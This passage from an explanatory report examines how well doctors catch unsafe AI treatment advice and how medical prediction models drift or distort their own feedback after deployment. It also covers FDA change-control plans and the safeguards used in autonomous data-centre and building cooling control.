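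If the AI Clinician cut mortality from 22% to 8%, as its 2018 scores imply, a randomised trial of about 200 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a more realistic improvement, from 20% to 18%.

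## Whether doctors catch unsafe recommendations

The assurance case for the AI Clinician included no evidence that doctors would reject its bad recommendations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would reject bad advice about the same two treatments, fluids and vasopressors.

In a mock ward at Imperial College London, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They could examine a mannequin, read a paper chart and a monitor, and question a researcher who played a nurse and gave scripted answers. Each doctor chose doses for the next hour, saw the doses an AI system supposedly recommended, and then chose again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

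The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaky heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Asking a senior helps only if one is available and spots the problem. Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then tried three times to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors gave in and accepted the unsafe doses.

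Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's data. They may have spotted the unsafe doses because they were so far from the ones they had just chosen. That comparison would catch an extreme dose but not a normal-looking dose that is wrong for this patient.

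### Three unsafe doses and 284 refusals

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are unsafe, which is close to the rate in the AI Clinician's safety study. If doctors behave as they did in the simulation, the results are:

- unsafe recommendations that get through: 20 × 0.17 = 3.4
- safe recommendations that doctors refuse: 980 × 0.29 = 284

Doctors would refuse about 301 recommendations, only one in 18 of which would be for an unsafe dose. The study's 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stop is 75% to 91%, so between two and five unsafe doses would get through.

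Refusing a safe dose doesn't necessarily harm the patient, because the doctor's own dose may be just as good. The doctors in the simulation chose widely different doses for the same patient, so many refusals were probably ordinary disagreements about treatment. But if the software's doses are better on average, refusing 29% of them wastes much of the benefit.

### Why the real figure could be lower or higher

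Several features of the experiment made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be on a ward. The errors were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have led doctors to stop more of them. Doctors had no time pressure and no other patients. The researchers told them that the AI had done well on old records but had not been tested prospectively, which gave them reason to doubt it. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, whereas on a ward, a doctor who has seen hundreds of good ones in a row may stop checking.

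The researchers also asked about every recommendation, so no doctor missed one by being busy elsewhere.

Other features of the study may have made oversight look worse. Intensive care doctors usually set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the dose, so prescribing exact hourly doses was unfamiliar. In the study, they made one decision per patient and couldn't watch the patient's response and correct the dose. The nurse argued for the unsafe dose, while a real nurse might be the first to object. Doctors who used the same software for months might also learn where it tends to go wrong and refuse fewer of its safe recommendations.

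### Errors that look plausible

Doctors do much worse when the errors are less obvious. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings and then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

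Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% in the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, which means they accepted about 42% of its mistakes. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy held steady, but many then changed correct answers to match the AI's. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The Imperial doctors also chose a dose first, so that step alone probably doesn't explain why they did so well. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence fell faster than their trust in it.

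Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

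Doctors who received the flawed suggestions averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

Experience gives doctors some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

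Doctors may not learn from the results of their decisions either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly sorted invented patients into those who were very sensitive to a drug and those who weren't. The physicians treated the patients and could have discovered from the responses that both groups were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so.

### Doctors who improve bad advice

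The best evidence in favour of oversight also comes from sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians advice from a real model, including its mistakes. Off-policy evaluation had suggested that the model chose better treatments than doctors overall, but that this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers therefore tested six complex cases, for which five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

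| How the treatment was chosen | Best-rated treatments |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 47.1% |
| Always following the AI's single recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physician shown a single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physician shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physician shown one to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation made far better treatment choices than the AI did. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same vasopressor dose with a little less fluid, and these adjusted plans were usually much better. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. Physicians who saw a recommendation still chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad. They also made better choices than unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically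 significant, so the trial is better evidence that doctors can correct bad advice than that receiving it improves their decisions.

Lists of options worked less well, although they should have left physicians more freedom. Physicians shown treatments to avoid tended to avoid them even when one of them was a good choice.

### Doctors who spoil good advice

A doctor can also make a good system's decisions worse. On the first ten heart recordings, participants were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time. In a study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and were right in only 33 of those. After seeing the AI's advice, they corrected 384 of their own errors and introduced 46 new ones, so it still helped them overall.

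*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compared results from six clinical settings, covering 8,723 individual judgements. In all six, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but the AI alone did best. Medical Economics describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results where people were better at the task than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better.

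Better teamwork between doctors and AI might change this. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 American doctors used a system that compared their reasoning with its own and commented on the differences. They scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% using ordinary resources, and the AI alone did not score significantly higher. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors with an AI assistant scored below leading models alone. But they would have outscored the assistant if they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, so the plans and the recommendations each contained something the other lacked.

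An AI is also a poor check on a doctor's answer if it has already read that answer. When doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial gave their opinion first, the AI's supposedly independent list unexpectedly included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

Most of these studies measure average accuracy, but software can beat doctors on average and still recommend a fatal dose once in a thousand cases. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to stop only clearly dangerous doses and discourage them from adjusting the rest. The Imperial results suggest that doctors are reasonably good at stopping dangerous doses, though they also stopped many that weren't dangerous.

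### Do doctors lose their skills?

Oversight also depends on doctors keeping the skills they need to judge the software. The evidence on this comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors began using AI for other patients. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

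*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
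| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. This is reassuring, but the doctors averaged only about 134 colonoscopies each with AI, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer afterwards. The trial can't rule out a small loss of skill, or a larger one after years of use.

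Doctors may lose the skill of choosing drug doses more easily than the skill of spotting polyps, because a doctor who approves doses an AI recommends may stop working them out. A doctor using polyp-detection software still has to steer the instrument and look at the bowel.

### Asking a doctor only when the software is unsure

The software could ask a doctor for help only with difficult cases, instead of having a doctor review everything. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and tests it on invented patients and on the records of 587 people with ovarian cancer.

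Five neural networks each estimate the long-term value of every treatment, and the system recommends the one with the highest average. For each treatment, it also divides the standard deviation of the five estimates (σ) by the size of their average (μ). It then calculates

u = tanh(largest value of σ / |μ|)

and flags the patient for an expert if u is above 0.2. In practice, this happens when the standard deviation for any treatment is more than about 20% of the average.

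For example, estimates of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a standard deviation of 0.7, or 7% of the average, so the system continues. Estimates of 7, 7, 10, 12 and 14 have the same average but a standard deviation of 3.1, or 31%, so it flags the patient.

This rule can miss uncertainty about which treatment is best. Suppose the top two treatments have average values of 100 and 98, each with a standard deviation of 15. The networks may rank them differently, but neither treatment reaches the 20% threshold, so the rule doesn't trigger human review. A better rule would trigger review when the networks rank different treatments first.

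As a second safeguard, fixed rules check vital signs and block treatments that are unsuitable for the patient. Very low blood oxygen triggers a cautious fallback and a mandatory call to an expert. These rules still work if all five networks are wrong, but they catch only the dangers that someone thought to include. For the cancer patients, they mainly checked the recorded stage, tumour status, age and general fitness, so the reported 100% compliance doesn't show that the recommended treatments were right.

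The system flagged 13.1% of the invented cases and 39.9% of the cancer cases for expert help. In the tests, the system's own outcome model provided that help instead of a doctor, so the experiment measured how often the system flags cases, not whether flagging them makes patients safer. The system also collects flagged cases and selects a varied batch for review, which is an efficient way to train a model but doesn't help a patient who needs an immediate decision.

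### How many unsafe cases must the software flag?

The value of selective review depends on whether the flagged cases include the unsafe ones. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, that the software flags 131, and that doctors stop the same shares of safe and unsafe ones as in the Imperial study.

| Cases the doctor reviews | Unsafe doses that get through | Safe doses refused |
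|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 3 | 284 |
| 131, including all 20 unsafe ones | 3 | 32 |
| 131, including 18 unsafe ones | 5 | 33 |
| 131, including 10 unsafe ones | 12 | 35 |

Having doctors review only the recommendations the software flags avoids about 250 needless refusals. But if the software flags only half of its unsafe recommendations, more than three times as many get through as when doctors review all 1,000 cases. Doctors might check 131 cases more carefully than 1,000, but they would still miss the unsafe recommendations that the software didn't flag.

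### Why five networks can share one mistake

Disagreement among the networks is a useful warning when a patient is unlike those in the training data, because the networks have to extrapolate and their outputs often differ. It doesn't reveal a mistake that all the networks learned from the same records.

Suppose network i estimates a treatment's value as

truth + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error common to all five networks and eᵢ is an error of its own. The standard deviation depends only on how the estimates differ from each other, so b cancels out. Training on more records of the same kind tends to shrink eᵢ but leaves b unchanged, so the networks can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

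Five networks trained on the insulin records with unlogged meals from the earlier example would agree closely, but all five would wrongly predict that insulin raises blood glucose.

Qin and colleagues train their outcome model to reduce this kind of bias, but they acknowledge that the method can't remove bias from factors missing from the records. Their simulated expert was trained on the same records, so its answers could confirm the networks' mistake.

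A warning is more useful if it comes from a different source than the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning with 72 doctors, who saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light showing how three language models from different families rated the accuracy of the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The three models probably learned from much of the same text as ChatGPT, so they may share some of its errors. For drug doses, a model built on physiological equations would be a more independent check on a network trained on records.

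Hospitals should also send doctors a random sample of cases in which the software was confident. In the last row of the table, 10 of the 869 unflagged recommendations are unsafe. A random sample of 100 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them, though the doctor would still have to recognise it. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice a failing system, because they can compare its results across many patients.

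## Models that go out of date after approval

A model's accuracy can fall even when nobody has changed the software, a problem called model drift. A hospital may detect it by comparing the model's results across many patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how hard drift is to recognise. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to American hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score is high enough. It is a prediction model and not a digital twin, because it doesn't simulate the patient's body or compare treatments. It is still a useful comparison because a hospital twin would depend on the same records, laboratory tests and clinical habits, and very few medical twins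 have been used, as this model has, in hundreds of hospitals for years.

### An alert that missed two thirds of cases

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it; guessing would do so 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

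Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. However, raising the threshold would also cause the model to miss more cases.

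Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after clinicians had intervened.

The 2021 result is therefore poor evidence of drift, since the model may never have worked better at Michigan. To show drift, researchers would have to test the same model in the same hospital, with the same definition of sepsis, at two different times.

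### More alerts from fewer patients

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a more sudden change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

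Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients triggering alerts would have risen only to 953 / 6,634 = 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or had a new disease.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so many of those alerts may have been right. Even correct alerts could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Pausing them was a reasonable fallback because staff could still look for sepsis themselves, but the hospital had to decide without knowing whether the model had become less accurate.

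### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. The first used one fixed formula everywhere, but the second uses a large set of decision trees that each health system can train on its own past patients. The trees are trained to predict sepsis under a clinical definition called Sepsis-3.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table gives the range of results across the four systems, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

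| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a patient with sepsis above one without | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. As Epic advises, the results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

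*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The model ranked patients correctly 89% of the time under Sepsis-3. This fell to 75% when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The drop at the other four systems was small.

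Dutta and colleagues found no drift, but they looked for it over less than six months, and no clinician saw the scores. Their study therefore couldn't detect drift caused by doctors acting on the alerts.

Hospitals also have to install the better version. In August 2025, nearly three years after version 2's release, Epic reported that 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used version 1.

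### Patients, measurements and meanings

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a dataset shift as a difference between the training data and later data in the joint distribution of the inputs x and the outcome y. That distribution can be split into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) describes which patients the hospital treats, and P(y | x) describes how likely the outcome is for a patient with given signs. The recorded values of x and y can also change when a laboratory buys a new analyser or a hospital adopts new codes, even if the patients stay the same.

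A change in the patients alone can make a model look worse. Suppose an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without it. If 6% of patients have sepsis, 28% of the alerts are right. If the share with sepsis falls to 3%, only 16% are right, even though the model recognises sepsis as well as before.

A change in coding can have an even larger effect. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A hospital that switched from the broadest definition to the narrowest would immediately record 59% fewer cases.

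The link between a patient's signs and their outcome can change. For example, if a new antibiotic makes the same fever and blood pressure less dangerous, a model trained before the antibiotic arrived will overestimate the risk.

A digital twin updates itself, which sounds like a cure for drift, but whether updating helps depends on what changed.

| What changed | Example | What updating does |
|---|---|---|
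| The patient | Failing kidneys make a drug last longer | Usually helps, because new readings bring the twin closer to the patient's present condition |
| The measurement | A new sensor reads blood pressure 10 mmHg too low | Makes the twin worse, because it treats the error as a change in the patient and recommends more drug |
| The link between signs and outcome | A new treatment makes the same signs less dangerous | Helps if the data include the treatment, and can do harm if they don't |

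Updating can also hide the evidence of a fault. A fixed twin would keep predicting a pressure 10 mmHg above the new sensor's readings, and that gap would alert an engineer. Updating soon closes the gap by bringing the twin's predictions into line with the sensor. Developers could keep a frozen copy running beside the live twin and investigate when their predictions diverge.

### When a good alert looks like a bad one

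A model can also cause its own drift. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and keep 30 of those 50 from deteriorating, so the hospital records only 20 deteriorations. Anyone checking the alert against those records will conclude that it was right 20% of the time, when it was right 50%.

If the developer then retrains the model on these records, its risk estimate for patients with these signs falls to 20%. A hospital that sends alerts at a risk of 30% or more will stop flagging such patients. Doctors no longer give them extra treatment, and 50 of the next 100 deteriorate. Retraining on that year's records raises the estimate to 50% again, the alerts return, and the cycle repeats.

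Mixing in older records only delays the problem. If each year's records count equally, the estimated risk falls from 50% to 35% after one year of alerts, 30% after two and 27.5% after three, at which point the alerts stop.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success. It also describes the opposite loop, a self-fulfilling prophecy. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. Doctors withhold ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, from anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. These patients die, and a model retrained on their records predicts 0% survival. This loop is harder to notice because the model appears to become more accurate as it does more harm.

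An alert can also increase its measured accuracy by changing what clinicians record. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which makes the flagged patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results of their 2026 validation. However, recorded sepsis stayed at its historical rate at all four systems, so the effect was probably small.

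### What the simulations found

In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these loops using the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in two health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. Specificity here is the share of surviving patients that a model correctly does not flag.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
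| Retraining a model that predicts death, once, after doctors have acted on it | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Building that model after doctors had begun using another one, for kidney injury | It lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The last two scenarios are difficult for hospitals because one company's model can damage another's without either company changing anything. HealthDay (2023) reports that no updating method worked in every scenario. The researchers had to assume how doctors respond to alerts and how well treatment works. The size of these losses depends on both, so a real hospital's losses might be much smaller or much larger.

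Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the monitoring problem with a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and its apparent share of correct alerts by about 65%. A hospital that believed these figures might switch off an alert that was saving lives.

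### Recording treatment and holding back alerts

Vaid's team recommends tracking which patients a prediction has affected, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. This takes staff time and adds to the sensitive data hospitals hold, but it harms nobody directly, and other corrections depend on it.

The record alone doesn't correct the model, though. If a developer drops treated patients from the training data, the data loses the sickest patients. If the developer adds treatment as an input, the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk, through the same confounding that skewed the glucose networks. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes.

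The hospital could measure the model's accuracy much more reliably by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients. In the example above, about half of those patients would deteriorate, so the model's true accuracy is about 50%. But to estimate that figure to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 96 alerts. About 48 of those patients would deteriorate, compared with 19 if doctors had seen the alerts, so about 29 patients would deteriorate when treatment could have prevented it. The hospital would also have to repeat the measurement from time to time.

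Holding back alerts does the most harm when they work well, so it is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether they help. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole wards or hospitals to use a model or go without it, although they note that such trials are slow and expensive.

Causal modelling tries to calculate what would have happened without the alert. Ansari and colleagues derive the correction

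true share of correct alerts = observed share − C / P(A),

where P(A) is the share of all patients who get an alert and C is the change in the overall rate of deterioration caused by the model. If the 100 flagged patients came from a ward population of 1,000, P(A) is 0.1. The model prevented 30 deteriorations, so C is −0.03. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.50, which is right.

This method doesn't require withholding alerts from any patient, but the hospital has to know how well the treatment works. If confounding in the records makes the treatment appear to prevent only 10 deteriorations instead of 30, the corrected share comes out at 30%, and the model still looks much worse than it is. Patients would then be harmed because the hospital relied on an assumption that nobody can fully test. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it doesn't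 yet suit a twin that predicts blood pressure every few minutes.

A developer can instead build the model to predict each patient's risk under a stated treatment, or under no extra treatment, so that successful treatment no longer counts as a wrong prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". Without data from randomised trials, this approach needs the same assumptions about confounding.

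### Changes that FDA approves in advance

FDA reviews a particular version of a device, so a maker that significantly changes its software may need a new authorisation. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get some changes approved with the original application. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers these plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. FDA finalised its guidance on the plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

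A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The maker can then release the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

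A plan for a twin that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug might allow the maker to retrain the shared model every six months on records from named hospitals. It would specify the test data, the largest acceptable error and how to restore the old version. The plan would not cover adding a second drug or treating newborns.

Software that updates one patient's twin, however, is still doing what FDA authorised it to do, provided that the rule for making the update hasn't changed. For example, it might estimate from today's readings that the patient has become less sensitive to the drug. The maker has to validate the rule, because nobody can test every version of every patient's twin. Updating 10,000 twins once an hour produces 240,000 versions a day.

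The plan also needs to limit how far the twin can move from the version FDA reviewed. If the plan only capped changes in the estimated drug sensitivity at 5% a week, the estimate could grow by a factor of 1.05⁵² ≈ 12.6 in a year without breaking the rule. A limit measured from the original value would prevent this.

A twin that retrains continuously fits the plan least well, because feedback can corrupt the test as well as the training data. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 patients in the latest records deteriorated, so the original model, which predicts a 50% risk, fails the test, while the retrained model, which predicts 20%, passes. A plan that released whichever version best matched recent records would release the one that stops warning doctors. To prevent this, the plan could require each new version to pass a test on records from before the alerts began and to predict correctly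 what happens when treatment changes.

### Who checks after release?

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect drift, but this request created no new duty to monitor them. Makers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. This system is better at detecting a drained pump battery than an alert that misses a few more patients each month, because doctors may attribute the harm from each missed case to the disease.

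Wong and colleagues write in their 2026 validation that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. Balcarcel and colleagues write that there is little evidence or guidance on how to update models safely, and they call for regular audits and surveillance after release.

Monitoring can also be slow. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital has to wait a month to check each prediction. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well the model predicts five-day survival, as an early warning. A hospital can check a twin's 15-minute blood pressure forecasts almost immediately, though that doesn't test whether the twin correctly predicts how patients respond to treatment.

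## Automatic control of data-centre cooling and nuclear plants

Engineers can change an industrial plant's settings to see what happens, which doctors can seldom do with a patient's treatment. They can also install a separate device that shuts the plant down if the controller makes a dangerous error. Both advantages make it easier to hand control to software, but a nuclear plant needs more thorough testing and stronger protection than a data centre's cooling system, because a bad setting can damage the reactor's fuel rather than mostly waste electricity.

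### From advice to control at Google

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a cooling plant removes it. A typical plant has chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool water), pumps, fans and outdoor cooling towers. Their settings interact; for example, running a cooling tower harder uses more power in the tower but lets the chillers use less.

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the software cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. But staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the software control the cooling directly at several sites.

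*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that controls data-centre cooling. Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It keeps learning from the cooling plant's data, so it largely fits the definition of a digital twin, although Gamble and Gao don't use the term.

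They list eight safeguards, which the table groups by the problem each one addresses.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The software discards settings it is unsure about | Unfamiliar conditions | A confident mistake |
| The cloud software checks each setting against the operators' limits, and the local controller checks it again | Settings outside the limits | A bad setting that is inside both sets of limits |
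| Constant contact between the cloud and the plant, with continuous monitoring | Lost connections and broken limits | Harm that no limit describes |
| Automatic, gradual switch to a neutral state, with conventional rules as a backup | Failure of the AI | A fault that nothing detects |
| Operators can override the AI at any time | Anything an operator notices | Anything nobody notices |

Over nine months, the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%, compared with the same plants' past performance. The savings are smaller than the 40% reported for the earlier version, possibly because Google restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings. Google's announcement doesn't give the number of times the system broke a limit or an operator overrode it, so it is better evidence of savings than of safety.

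### Alternate days in two buildings

Google and DeepMind later tested a similar system with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month trials, one at a university and the other at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The AI and the rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. Under the AI, the university's plant used 9% less energy and the complex's plant used 13% less. This is a fairer test than Google's comparison with the past, especially since engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. But the trials mostly avoided the hottest and coldest seasons, and the AI saved least when the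 weather was hot and demand was high, so savings over a whole summer might be smaller.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still cites these trials as its evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It excludes Google's data centres because it found no public primary source showing that they used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, say the two systems' core algorithms are similar.

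At each step, the software in the buildings considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 conditions that had limits, such as water temperature. The software rejected a combination if

average prediction + standard deviation > limit.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. If the ten networks predict an average of 44.2°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the two add up to 44.7°F and the software accepts the combination. If the standard deviation is 1.2°F, they add up to 45.4°F and the software rejects it. Like the five networks in the cancer system, these ten can still all make the same mistake, which the rule won't detect.

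About 5% of the time, the software instead favoured promising settings whose results it was unsure about. Such experiments use a little extra energy but show what the settings do.

### A model that ignored the settings

Early versions of the model predicted energy use well without using the settings. The ordinary controller followed fixed rules, so the old records repeated many of the same settings, and the model could predict energy use from the other data. The insulin networks had learned a misleading effect from their records, but the settings here varied too little for the model to learn any effect.

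Luo and colleagues detected the problem by changing one setting in the model at a time and checking whether its prediction changed as expected. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a cooling demand of 200 tons (about 700 kW), but less at 800 tons. The researchers built a few dozen such tests and made the overall score the main criterion for releasing a new model, accepting larger forecasting errors in exchange for a better response to the settings. The expected answers came from engineers' knowledge and old data, so the tests could miss an error present in both.

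Even then, the model didn't learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The researchers solved this by training it only on data from periods when the AI was in control. That meant discarding the ordinary controller's data, of which there was about ten times as much, but the AI's data covered a much wider range of settings.

### When no setting was allowed

The building managers had never needed to write down every limit they worked within. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Some limits contradicted each other, so sometimes no setting satisfied them all and the ordinary controller took over. It also took over if a condition exceeded its limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could switch the AI off by hand.

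The ordinary controller was a good fallback partly because it already ran the plant every other day. An insulin pump's preset rates can be a less reliable fallback because they can go out of date while the software compensates for them.

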